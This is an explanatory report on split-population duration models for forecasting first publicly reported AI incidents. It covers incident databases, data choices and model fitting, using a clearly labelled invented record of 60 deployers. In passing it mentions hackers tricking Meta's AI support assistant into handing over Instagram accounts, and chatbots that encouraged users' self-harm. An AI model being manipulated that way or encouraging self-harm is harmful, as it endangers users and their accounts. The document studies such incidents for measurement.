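# Split-population duration models and the forecasting of publicly reported AI incidents from few cases

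## What a split-population model is and why it might suit AI incidents

A split-population duration model is a statistical model of the time until an event that some of the units under study will never have. Fitting one jointly estimates the share of units that can have the event and how soon those units tend to have it. Researchers have used such models to study cancer patients, released prisoners and young democracies. Medical researchers call them mixture cure models, because the patients who never have the event are those whom treatment has cured.

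AI incidents, events in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm, look like another candidate for a split-population model. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three public databases and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Most organisations that use AI have probably never appeared in any of those databases. Some run systems that could hardly hurt anybody, while others may have had an incident that no journalist heard about. These two groups look the same in the public record, and a forecast built on that record is more useful if a model can separate them.

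### Time until an event

Duration data record how long each unit was observed and whether the event occurred in that time. The unit can be a patient, a product or a country. For AI incidents, it will usually be a deployer (an organisation that puts an AI system into use), and the event will be its first publicly reported incident.

Units without an event are harder to handle. If a deployer has gone five years without a reported incident when observation ends, its waiting time is at least five years and may be infinite. Statisticians call such a unit censored. Dropping the censored units would leave only those that had incidents. Treating the censored units as safe would assume they will never have an incident, when the model is meant to estimate how likely that is.

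Duration models use two functions to describe the time until an event. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that a unit at risk of the event has not had it by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The hazard is the rate at which events occur among units that have not yet had one. A hazard of 0.10 a year means roughly one event a year for every ten such units.

Duration data are usually plotted as a Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the fraction of units still without an event at each moment. In an imaginary group of five deployers, one has a reported incident after one year and another after three. A third closes down at year two without an incident, and the last two still have none when observation stops at year five. At year one, one of the five deployers has an incident, so the curve drops from 1 to 0.80. At year two the curve does not move, but the closed firm leaves the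 group. At year three, one of the three remaining deployers has an incident, so the curve drops to 0.80 × 2/3, or 0.53, and stays there.

Counting the closed firm as permanently safe would have given 0.60, and excluding it would have given 0.50. The Kaplan–Meier estimate includes the firm's two years without an incident and treats its risk after that as the same as the other firms'.

A plateau, a long flat stretch at the right-hand end of the curve, suggests that some units may be immune. But Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, point out that the curve can end above zero by chance even when every unit is at risk. With five deployers, a plateau is almost no evidence of immunity.

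### What an ordinary model gets wrong

An ordinary duration model assumes that every unit eventually has the event, including censored units, which had not had it when observation ended. If many of these units are in fact immune, the model spreads the observed events over units that could never have had them. *Splitting it Up* (Beger, Hill and colleagues, 2025) explains that the estimated hazard is then too high for the immune units and too low for the rest.

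An invented record, used as the example throughout, shows how large the error can be. It follows 60 deployers, each for five years from first deployment. Nine have a first reported incident, at years 0.4, 0.7, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4, 3.0, 3.7 and 4.3, and the other 51 are censored at year five. The time to first incident or censoring adds up to 274 deployer-years, so the simplest ordinary model, which has a constant hazard, gives every deployer a rate of 9/274, or 0.033 a year. That rate implies that 15% of deployers have an incident within five years, which matches the total of nine out of 60.

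Now suppose we knew that only 12 of the 60 deployers could ever have an incident, the nine that did and three more. Those 12 spent 34 deployer-years waiting, so their hazard is 9/34, or 0.26 a year, which is eight times the ordinary estimate. The hazard of the other 48 is zero. Over the next ten years, the ordinary model implies that about 14 more deployers will have a first reported incident, but if only these 12 can have one, at most three more will.

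Nobody knows which deployers are the 12, so a split-population model estimates the at-risk share, π, instead. The fraction of all units still without an event at time t is then (1 − π) + πS(t), where S(t) is the fraction of at-risk units still without an event. As time passes, S(t) falls to zero and the overall fraction approaches 1 − π, the never-at-risk share.

The information about π comes largely from how events become less frequent over time. At-risk units leave the waiting group as they have their events and immune ones never leave, so the group's hazard falls. In the invented record, it falls from 0.042 a year in the first two and a half years to 0.023 in the next two and a half. The model predicts a fall, but this one is based on only nine incidents, six in the first half and three in the second. A constant hazard would put at least six of the nine in the first half about three times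 in ten. The hazard would also fall if no deployers were immune but all of them grew more careful with experience.

### From cancer to coups

The idea goes back to J. W. Boag, who in 1949 was studying how long cancer patients in England lived after treatment. According to Maller and colleagues, Boag saw that the survival times of those who died of the disease followed a regular curve, and reasoned that patients treated early enough would add a large group who were still alive and free of symptoms after ten years. Boag proposed a model with a permanently cured fraction and fitted it to data on 121 women with breast cancer. Maller and colleagues estimate this fraction at 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.48) directly from the Kaplan–Meier curve for the same women. Berkson and Gage applied the idea to cancer survival in 1952, and a large medical literature followed.

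The second use of the model was in studying returns to prison. In *Predicting Criminal Recidivism Using "Split Population" Survival Time Models*, Schmidt and Witte (1987) followed people released from North Carolina prisons between July 1977 and June 1978 for 70 to 81 months, to see who returned and when. The *Journal of Econometrics* published the work in 1989. They fitted their models to 1,540 people and tested the predictions on 3,078 others. Five ordinary models, which differed only in the assumed shape of the waiting times, implied that between 52% and 94% would be back in prison within 25 years. The split model they preferred estimated that 45% would ever return, close to the figure of roughly one half suggested by the few very long studies. Allowing for people who would never return also improved the predictions. With the same assumed shape, it reduced the largest gap between the predicted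 and actual share returned, at any point in the follow-up, from 3.7 percentage points to 0.5.

The split also let Schmidt and Witte study whether a person ever returned separately from how soon, which an ordinary model cannot do. Race and sex were related only to whether a person returned, and two indicators of the type of previous offence were related only to how soon.

Svolik (2008), in *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation*, applied the same distinction to democracies. Some survive because they have consolidated, and others only because circumstances have so far been favorable. Economic development, the type of executive and the type of authoritarian past were related to whether a democracy consolidated. Among democracies that had not consolidated, only recessions were associated with the timing of a collapse. Svolik also found that earlier studies had greatly underestimated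 the risk of early reversals and overestimated the risk of late ones, as would be expected from a model that treats no democracy as immune. Later work used split-population models for regular forecasts. According to Beger and colleagues, they were among the models used to predict five kinds of political conflict in the Integrated Crisis and Early Warning System project.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how freely to use the model. Bartels, in *Advances in Duration Modeling*, a short guide for political scientists, sees little harm in trying it, because if every unit is at risk after all, the estimate of π comes out at one and the model reduces to the ordinary one. Medical statisticians have found more reason for caution. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, cite a re-analysis of six cancer trials, each at an earlier and a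 later follow-up date. Estimates of average survival from the early data could differ meaningfully from the later ones, and nobody could have predicted the direction. Bartels's argument holds when there is enough data to push the estimate of π to one, but with few cases and a short observation period, the estimate can take almost any value.

### Why AI incidents, and what stands in the way

A split-population model might suit AI incidents because reported incidents are concentrated among a few companies. Of the 9,001 incidents in their merged databases, Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 to the securities filings of companies listed in the United States, and five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) accounted for 76% of those. Most deployers almost certainly have no reported incident, although this is an inference because incident databases do not list organisations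 without one. Deployers also plausibly differ in kind. A firm that uses a language model to sort its own invoices and a firm that runs driverless taxis are exposed to different events, so luck alone would not explain why one has a reported incident and the other does not.

An AI system can count as "never at risk" if its chance of a publicly reported incident is negligible, even though harm is possible. For practical purposes, this includes an invoice-sorting system with one chance in ten thousand of making the news in a decade. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues make the same allowance for patients. No patient is immune to death, so they treat patients as cured if their hazard becomes negligible after enough time.

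A search of preprints in December 2026 found no split-population model of AI incidents, but it did not cover the wider web, where one may exist. The closest work it found, *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), applies hazard methods to AI agents attempt by attempt. None of the records audited for that paper contained enough information to estimate the hazards. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open problem which forecasting methods from other safety-critical fields would suit AI incidents.

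One good reason nobody has simply borrowed the model is the small number of events. Schmidt and Witte fitted their models to 1,540 people, and even with Boag's 121 patients, the cured fraction could be anywhere between a fifth and a half. The invented record has nine incidents, a plausible number for one sector in one country.

The observation period is also short. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so few deployers of similar chatbots have more than four years of history. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues show that short follow-up can hide a plateau in the survival curve. They took 261 leukaemia patients and counted death, relapse and failure to reach remission as events. With the full follow-up of 7.3 years, the curve levels off at 0.33, and the last event comes at 4.6 years. When the same data are cut off at one year, the curve is still falling, and patients who will never relapse cannot be distinguished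 from those who have not relapsed yet.

The third difficulty is that AI incidents can go unrecorded, whereas doctors in the cancer trials can generally establish whether a patient has died. Incident databases depend on news coverage, and as Allmendinger and colleagues note, they miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking organisations. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 matched incidents in their securities filings. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats database counts as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, even where a database counts some incidents too generously. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, call the state before any known case "no evidenced occurrence", because an empty record may reflect poor detection.

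In a split-population model, unreported incidents cause a worse error than an undercount. A deployer whose incidents never become public stays on the plateau of the survival curve, and the model treats it as never at risk. A longer observation period may not correct this, because a deployer that can keep its incidents quiet will stay on the plateau permanently.

### Three things to forecast

Much confusion about incident forecasts comes from not specifying what is being forecast. One possible target is the number of incidents that happen, which matters most to the people who might be harmed but can't be determined from public records alone. According to Abraham and colleagues, a raw count combines how often harm occurs for a given amount of use, how much use there is, and how readily people notice and report incidents. Reports can double because systems got worse, because twice as many people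 use them, or because newspapers started covering incidents more. Estimating the number of incidents from reports requires the reporting probability, r, which is the chance that an incident that happened enters the public record. An estimate of r has to come from a source other than those records.

Another target is the number of reported incidents. A public record can support this forecast directly if reporting habits stay roughly the same. But a model of first events covers only part of that number, because it counts each deployer once, at its first reported incident. Since five companies account for three-quarters of the matched incidents, many reports must be of later incidents at deployers already counted.

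The remaining target to forecast is which deployers will have their first reported incident. An insurer or a regulator with few inspectors would want this forecast, but it requires more information than forecasting a total. If three of the 51 deployers with no reported incident in the invented record are still at risk, then based on the dates alone, each of the 51 has about a 6% chance of being one of them. Telling them apart requires information about the deployers, such as what their systems do and to whom.

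The discussion below covers reported incidents and the deployers that will have them, not all incidents that occur. Even within that limit, earlier studies give reason for modesty. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues regard the model as a description of proportions in a population, not a tool for classifying individuals. Schmidt and Witte used each prisoner's age, record and drug use to make individual predictions, which were more accurate than any before them. They still judged the predictions too poor to justify using them to decide whom to keep in prison.

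## Turning incident reports into data on who was at risk and for how long

A duration model requires data on when each deployer's time at risk began, when observation ended, and whether observation ended with a reported incident. Incident databases hold part of this information for deployers that had incidents and none for the others. Whoever builds the dataset has to find the rest elsewhere and make half a dozen choices, most of which change what the at-risk share means.

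### Which database

Three public databases try to cover AI incidents of every kind. In one of them, the AI Incident Database, anyone can submit a news article, court filing or social media post, and a human editor decides whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an old one. An event qualifies if somebody alleges harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment and an AI system played a part. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, suggest asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed about 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. In spring 2026 the database held 1,460, nearly twice as many. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 123 named contributors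 had sent in 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, and most of them passed on articles they happened to read.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to compile its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor from news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. In an incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard could plausibly lead to one of these harms. In spring 2026 the monitor held 14,530 entries, of which 9,218 were incidents and 5,312 were hazards.

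The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also takes submissions from the public. Its definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues reproduce, covers sudden events that become public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis and that cause or could cause harm. After removing duplicates, Allmendinger and colleagues counted 2,872 incidents since 2016 in AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database combined.

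For a study that can use only one of the three, the AI Incident Database is probably the best choice. It has separate fields for who built a system and who used it, and its editors follow written rules for dating incidents, but its coverage depends on what a fairly small group of people read. The OECD monitor picks up far more news, but language models replaced its older machine-learning method in November 2024, so a jump in incidents around that date may come from the change in software. AIAAIC adds incidents that the others lack, but its dates can be too coarse for measuring waiting times of a few months. When Turri and Dzombak compared the databases' fields for *Why We Need to Know More*, AIAAIC gave only the year of an incident. Merging all three gives the most events, which is a strong reason to do it when events are this scarce, provided somebody removes the duplicates.

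Keeping a dated copy of the data is also worthwhile. According to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), the AI Incident Database's counts change even for past years. Atherton and McGregor add that a company's count can change without any new incident when editors merge two names for it.

### What counts as an incident

Incident databases and official definitions differ on whether to count near misses. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, as does the European Union's legal definition of a serious incident. The AI Incident Database includes near misses, and AIAAIC includes events that could have caused harm. Including near misses adds events when there are only a handful, but they probably reach the news less regularly than injuries do, which makes the reporting probability even harder to estimate.

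Legal definitions can be narrower still. California's "critical safety incident" applies only to the most advanced models and covers events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. A record built on a legal definition would match the reports that companies have to file, but for now it would probably contain almost no events.

The definition also determines who can be at risk. An invoice-sorting system can leak personal data but cannot run over a pedestrian, so more deployers are at risk of a privacy incident than of a road accident. An at-risk share for AI incidents in general combines these groups, so it helps to choose one type of harm before counting. *A pragmatic classification framework* contains a useful template: among a given group with a given exposure, how many events of one kind occur in a given period? For example, among hospitals in one country that use AI to read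 scans, how many have a first reported injury to a patient within five years of starting to use it?

Counting only privacy incidents looks safer than counting only serious ones, because type of risk seems easier to classify consistently than severity. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models sort incidents by type of risk, and the models' agreement was 0.88 to 0.90 on a similar scale. Ten incidents is a tiny sample, though, and the two models came from the same company, so they may well share mistakes.

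### Which unit to follow

The unit could be a product, a developer, a deployer or a whole sector in one country. A product is closest to the cause of the harm, but products change while keeping their names. Atherton and McGregor caution against assuming that a system named in 2022 is technically the same one in 2026. Popular products also reach so many people that nearly every such product will have an incident eventually. Paeth and colleagues point out that when a chatbot has millions of users, even a small chance of a false answer affects thousands. If every unit is at risk, a split-population model has no risk-free group to separate from the rest.

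Developers are easier to identify than deployers. In the coding by Allmendinger and colleagues, the two models agreed better on who had provided a system (0.86 to 0.92) than on who had deployed it (0.66 to 0.84). But there are few large developers, and most of them had their first incident long ago. Sectors are also few, and a sector has its first event as soon as any firm in it has an incident.

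Deployers are numerous and use AI in very different ways, as the model requires, and they are the organisations a regulator would inspect. However, their identity is less certain, and with nine events, misidentifying one deployer affects a ninth of the evidence.

"Deployer" also needs a definition. The AI Incident Database applies the term to anyone who intentionally used the system, including attackers. When hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into handing over Instagram accounts in April 2026, the database listed both Meta and the hackers as deployers. Allmendinger and colleagues counted only Meta, following the EU's AI Act, which defines a deployer as anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for private use. Only this narrower definition works for a duration model, because nobody can list the hackers who have not yet attacked anything.

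The data also need a rule for whether a subsidiary's incidents count as its parent company's. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute Instagram's incidents to Meta, whereas editors of the AI Incident Database keep parent companies and subsidiaries separate. Either rule works, as long as the list of deployers without incidents follows the same one.

### When the clock starts and which date stops it

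The natural start of the time at risk is the day a deployer first put its system into use, since the system cannot harm anybody before then, but few organisations announce that day. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of tax fraud against families. Paeth and colleagues note that even in this well-known case, it is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use.

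A rough deployment date for each firm is usually a better start for its clock than a common calendar date, which is easier to use and exact but wrong for most firms. For example, a study of chatbots could start every clock at ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A firm that adopted its first chatbot in 2025 would then be recorded as going more than two years without an incident, even though it had no chatbot during that time.

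Even with the right starting date, one year at risk can involve much more use than another. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver, and in February 2026 that the total had passed 200 million. Its cars drove about as far in those seven months as in all the years before. A duration model treats those months like any others unless it includes a measure of use. *A pragmatic classification framework*, which cites both announcements, notes that for most types of harm, figures on use either don't exist or aren't public.

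A duration can end either when the harm happens or when the first report of it appears, and databases tend to mix the two. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to prefer the date of the harmful event. If that is unknown, editors may use the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, then the date of the first public report, and finally the publication date of the main source. The same column can therefore contain both the day a car hit someone and the day a lawyer filed a complaint about a harm that happened two years earlier.

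Allmendinger and colleagues used the date the harm began for the 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents where they could find it, and the date in the database for the rest. Where they had both, the database's date was later by a median of 117 days, and by at least 485 days for a quarter of incidents. Their findings about corporate filings held with either date, but waiting times are more sensitive to the choice. When they knew only the year in which a harm began, they placed it on 1 January. This matters little in a comparison with annual filings, but in a duration model it would shorten the waiting time by about six months on average, and could even put a deployer's first incident before its first deployment. A better solution is to give the model the whole year as the range of possible dates.

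Report dates are easier to find, and they fit a forecast of when incidents will become public. Harm dates are better for studying how risk changes as deployers gain experience, because report dates include the delay before the story came out. The worst option is to use whichever date the database has. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page links to a chart of the gap between each incident and its first report, which is worth checking before choosing.

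### First incidents or all of them

Using only each deployer's first incident discards most of the data, but it suits a small record. One incident is enough to establish that a deployer was at risk, so later incidents add nothing directly to the estimate of the at-risk share. They would help estimate how often at-risk deployers have incidents, but repeated incidents at the same company are not independent, since reporters probably watch a company more closely once it has been in the news.

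Repeated failures are also hard to count, and Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. The choice can change the count greatly. *A pragmatic classification framework* includes a case study of chatbots that encouraged suicide or self-harm among users in the United States, or failed to discourage it. Twelve entries in the AI Incident Database matched for 2025, and together they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because an entry can describe a pattern among thousands of users.

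Using only each deployer's first incident also reduces the harm from duplicate entries. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database with 4,743 reports attached, about five per incident. The database's editors add later articles, lawsuits and regulators' findings to the original entry. The OECD monitor collects articles on an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later ones are likely to enter as separate events. If an article in May creates a second entry for an accident in March, the count of all incidents rises by one, but the date of the deployer's first incident stays the same. However, a late article about an accident from before the study period can be mistaken for a first incident.

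Merging too many records is worse than merging too few. A single entry can cover a whole series of similar failures, and if the series involved five deployers but the entry names only one, the first events of the other four are missing from the data. When Allmendinger and colleagues combined the three databases, they compared similar records dated within 45 days of each other and had a language model decide which described the same incident. They told it to keep records separate when unsure, because a wrong match erases an incident, while a missed match leaves a duplicate. This is the right default for data on first incidents.

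### Finding the deployers that had no incident

The main obstacle to working out who was at risk is that no incident database lists the deployers without a reported incident. Atherton and McGregor warn that their database does not supply a denominator for calculating rates.

Leaving out the deployers without incidents makes the estimated incident rate too high. In the invented record, the nine deployers with incidents waited 19 years in total, which gives a rate of 9/19, or 0.47 a year. With all 60 deployers, the rate is 0.033. Including firms that never really used AI makes the estimated never-at-risk share too high. If 60 such firms were added to the original 60, the share without an incident after five years would rise from 85% to 92.5%, and a split-population model would count most of the added firms as never at risk.

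Allmendinger and colleagues provide an example of a usable list, although they built it to study whether companies had warned investors about a risk before it caused harm. They used a language model to identify, from the articles about each incident, the organisations that had provided or deployed the system. They kept an incident if one of those organisations, or its owner at the time if it was a brand or subsidiary, filed reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. This left 2,230 incidents, and they collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies.

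Company filings have much of what a duration study needs. Each company has a permanent identification number and its filings have dates, so a researcher can check whether it was under observation on a given day, which incident databases don't allow. For every quarter since 2016, Allmendinger and colleagues could count how many of their companies had a current annual filing, and the number ranged from 240 to 316.

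But all 328 companies are on the list because they had an incident, so a split-population model fitted to them would estimate the at-risk share at one. Researchers could correct this by starting with every company that files with the SEC, keeping those that use AI, and treating those without an incident as censored. The filings could help identify AI users, since 72% of the S&P 500 named AI as a material risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023.

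The dates on which companies first disclosed AI risks would be a poor guide to when their time at risk began. Allmendinger and colleagues recorded 972 occasions on which a company first disclosed a particular type of AI risk. Of these, 27% fell in the first quarter of 2024, when many companies filed their first annual report covering a full year since ChatGPT's release. The companies can hardly have all deployed their systems at once, so the date of a first disclosure mostly reflects what lawyers and investors were worried about at the time.

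A list of SEC filers also leaves out private companies. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company that files with the SEC, and OpenAI had more incidents than any filer except Alphabet.

Some sectors have better lists. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised, with the date of each decision, though a device may reach hospitals much later or not at all. California names the companies that hold permits to test driverless cars and requires them to report collisions, so researchers can check media reports against official ones. For most other uses of AI, a researcher would have to compile a list from trade directories, procurement records and surveys, and it would be incomplete.

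### How thousands of incidents become nine

Nine events is a realistic number even with several thousand incidents on file, because these choices quickly reduce the count. Allmendinger and colleagues could compare 1,901 of their 2,230 incidents with filings from both before and after the incident. Those incidents belong to 145 companies, so a model of first events could use at most 145 incidents.

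Restricting the data to one type of harm reduces the number of cases again. Only 64 of the 1,901 incidents concerned disinformation or surveillance, and 40 concerned the concentration of power, over more than ten years and across all sectors. For the case study of chatbots and self-harm, the whole AI Incident Database yielded two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Three of the 12 described safety tests and another three were composite stories about many users, which leaves eight individual cases in two years. Keeping only the first case for each company could lower that number further.

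The invented record is the size one might expect after all of this. It gives the time of each harm in years since first deployment.

| Deployer | Enters | Leaves | First reported incident | Deployer-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | yes | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.7 | yes | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.1 | yes | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.5 | yes | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.9 | yes | 1.9 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.4 | yes | 2.4 |
| 7 | 0 | 3.0 | yes | 3.0 |
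| 8 | 0 | 3.7 | yes | 3.7 |
| 9 | 0 | 4.3 | yes | 4.3 |
| 10 to 60, each | 0 | 5.0 | no (censored) | 5.0 |
| All 60 | | | 9 yes, 51 censored | 274 |

In real data, some deployers would close down or abandon their systems before year five, and the "leaves" column would show when they did. The "enters" column, which is all zeros here, would often include nonzero values.

### Late entry and late reports

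A deployer enters late if observation begins after its clock has started. Suppose a study uses incidents from January 2016 onwards and one firm has been running its system since January 2013. The firm enters at year three, and its first three years do not count as time at risk, because the study could not have recorded an incident then. If the firm is known to have had an incident in 2014, the study has to exclude it, because its second incident would otherwise be counted as its first.

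Deployers that had an earlier incident are often missing from the list, so nobody knows about the incident. Statisticians call this left truncation. For example, a list of systems in use in 2022 would not include Facebook's face recognition, which Allmendinger and colleagues mention. Meta switched it off in late 2021 after a $650 million privacy settlement. The systems on such a list look safer than the full group was.

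The invented record can show how large this error is. Suppose the deployers came from a directory that listed firms one year after deployment and left out any that had already had an incident. Deployers 1 and 2 would be missing, leaving 58 deployers and seven incidents. Counting their time from deployment gives 272.9 deployer-years and a rate of 0.026 incidents per deployer-year, about a fifth too low. Counting from one year after deployment, when they joined the directory, gives 214.9 deployer-years and a rate of 0.033, which happens to match the rate from the full record.

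Left truncation also lowers the at-risk share. Suppose 12 of the original 60 deployers (20%) were at risk. After one year, 58 deployers still have had no incident, and 10 of them (17%) are at risk. Just after year three, 53 are left, and 5 of them (9%) are at risk. A model can allow for this by using each deployer's entry time and conditioning every probability on the deployer having had no incident before entering.

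Late reports cause a similar problem at the end of the observation period. Suppose a researcher downloads the data when each deployer reaches year five, and every incident takes 485 days, or 1.33 years, to enter the database. The incidents at years 3.7 and 4.3 would still be missing. The record would show seven incidents, the last at year three, followed by two years with none. That gap would look like the plateau that suggests immunity, but it would only reflect the reporting delay.

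The simplest remedy is to end the observation period earlier than the download. If the researcher ends all follow-up at year 3.67, every incident up to then has had time to appear. The record still has seven incidents, but the flat stretch at the end is eight months long instead of two years. The drawback is losing more than a year of follow-up from an already short record.

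## Fitting the model and reading its estimates

Fitting the model to the table of deployers means finding the at-risk share and the waiting times that make the observed record most probable. The likelihood is the probability of that record as a function of these unknown quantities. In a split-population model, it has one kind of term for deployers with an incident and another for deployers without one.

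### Building the likelihood

Deployer 3 in the invented record had its first reported incident at year 1.1. This required it to be at risk, which has probability π, and to have a waiting time of about 1.1 years. The density f(t) measures how probable a waiting time close to t is. It equals the hazard at t multiplied by S(t), because a deployer must reach t without an incident to have its first one then. Deployer 3 therefore contributes πf(1.1) to the likelihood.

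Deployer 10 went five years without an incident. Either it was never at risk, which has probability 1 − π, or it was at risk but had no incident before observation ended, which has probability πS(5). Nobody knows which is true, so its contribution to the likelihood is the sum, (1 − π) + πS(5).

Multiplying all 60 contributions gives the likelihood. Beger and colleagues write it in one line, with δ equal to 1 for a unit that had the event and 0 for a censored one:

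L = ∏ [π f(tᵢ)]^δᵢ × [(1 − π) + π S(tᵢ)]^(1 − δᵢ)

When π is 1, the likelihood becomes that of an ordinary duration model. If a deployer entered observation late, at time e, the researcher divides its contribution by (1 − π) + πS(e), the chance of reaching e without an incident. The formula assumes that leaving observation early is unrelated to risk. A firm that switches off its chatbot because complaints are increasing violates that assumption.

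The model still needs a formula for S(t). Three are common:

| Distribution | S(t) | Hazard | Path of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(−λt) | λ | constant |
| Weibull | exp(−(λt)^α) | αλ(λt)^(α − 1) | falls if α < 1, rises if α > 1 |
| Log-logistic | 1 / (1 + (λt)^α) | αλ(λt)^(α − 1) / (1 + (λt)^α) | falls if α ≤ 1, rises to a peak and then falls if α > 1 |

Here λ sets the speed and α the shape. The hazard may fall if deployers learn from their mistakes, or rise if use of their systems keeps growing. It could also rise and then fall, if a new system takes a year to spread through a firm and its worst faults take another year to fix.

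The data seldom show clearly which waiting-time distribution to use. Beger and colleagues fitted split-population models with Weibull and log-logistic waiting times to data on 290 coups in 162 countries between 1960 and 2000, and the two fitted about equally well. The choice still affects the estimate of π, because a falling hazard and a large immune group both make events less frequent over time.

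### The invented record

The exponential model is the simplest, and for the invented record it needs only four numbers: nine incidents, the 19 years those nine deployers waited in total, 51 censored deployers, and five years of follow-up. The log-likelihood is

9 ln π + 9 ln λ − 19λ + 51 ln[(1 − π) + π exp(−5λ)]

The likelihood is highest when the share of deployers at risk, π, is 0.245 and their rate of first reported incidents, λ, is 0.19 a year. On these estimates, half of the at-risk deployers have a first reported incident within 3.7 years. The ordinary model, which assumes that every deployer is at risk, gives a rate of 0.033 a year, so half of all deployers would have a first reported incident within 21 years.

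The two models describe the same 60 deployers very differently but fit the record almost equally well. The log-likelihood is −39.52 for the split model and −39.74 for the ordinary one, so the record is only 1.25 times as probable under the best-fitting split model as under the ordinary model, even though the split model has an extra parameter.

A profile likelihood shows how precisely the data determine π. For each value of π, the researcher finds the best-fitting rate and records how far the log-likelihood falls below its overall maximum. The 95% interval contains every π for which this drop is at most 1.92.

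| At-risk share π | Best rate per year | Drop in log-likelihood | Incidents the model expects in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.094 | 0.40 | 1.92 | 4.9 |
| 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 7.3 |
| 0.245 | 0.19 | 0 | 9.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.073 | 0.13 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.22 | 9.1 |

The interval for π runs from about 0.09 to 1. Its lower end is below 0.15, the share of the 60 deployers that had an incident, because π describes the wider population from which these 60 came. The 1.92 cut-off is an approximation for large samples, so with nine incidents both ends are rough.

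The last column of the table shows why the record can rule out very small values of π but no large ones. If only 9% of deployers were at risk, nine incidents among 60 would be surprisingly many. Once π is above about a quarter, however, a larger at-risk group with a lower rate produces almost the same number of incidents over five years. Only the timing of incidents can then distinguish these possibilities, and nine dates contain little information about timing. The follow-up would have to be long enough for a small group with a high rate and a large group with a low rate to produce clearly different patterns of incidents, and researchers can test whether it is.

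The estimate of 0.245 should always be reported with its interval. The flatness is compatible with most deployers being immune and with none being immune, so it isn't evidence that everyone is at risk.

Standard software can hide this. Many programs, including spduration, Beger and colleagues' package for the statistical language R, calculate standard errors from the curvature of the likelihood at its peak and estimate π on a logistic scale, where π = 1 lies at infinity. Intervals built this way can never include 1, whatever the data, so it is better to report the profile interval. For the invented record, the software's interval runs from 0.04 to 0.73, which appears to show that at least a quarter of deployers are immune.

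The estimate of π also depends on the assumed distribution. It is 0.16 with Weibull waiting times, for which the fitted hazard rises, and 0.20 with log-logistic ones. The log-likelihoods of the exponential, Weibull and log-logistic fits are within 0.42 of one another, and the 95% interval for π includes 1 under all three. But the number of censored deployers still at risk would be about six under the exponential model, three under the log-logistic and one under the Weibull, which is a large difference for anyone planning inspections.

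### From the share to a single deployer

The at-risk share applies to a deployer on the day it starts. After some years without an incident, the chance that it is at risk is lower, and the exponential fit shows by how much. Of 60 deployers, the fitted model expects 14.7 to be at risk. Nine of those have an incident within five years, which leaves 5.7 at risk among the 51 without one, or 11%. As a formula, the chance that a deployer still without an incident at time t is at risk is

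πS(t) / [(1 − π) + πS(t)]

Across the profile interval, this chance at year five runs from about 1% to 100%.

To have its first incident within the next h years, the deployer must be at risk, get past t without an incident, and then have one before t + h. The chance of that, given no incident so far, is

π[S(t) − S(t + h)] / [(1 − π) + πS(t)]

In the invented record this comes to 1.9% for the sixth year, against 3.2% under the ordinary model.

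Anyone who copies these formulas from the spduration documentation should take care. In the package's introductory guide, Beger and colleagues describe π(t) as the probability that a unit which has survived to time t is still at risk. They correctly explain that it falls over time. The expression they print for it, however, is

(1 − π) / [S(t) + (1 − π)(1 − S(t))]

The denominator multiplies out to (1 − π) + πS(t), so the expression is the probability of never having been at risk, which rises over time. For a deployer with five quiet years, it gives 89%, when the at-risk probability is 11%. The code in *Predict methods for spdur Objects* subtracts the expression from 1 to get the at-risk probability, so the package does not repeat the error.

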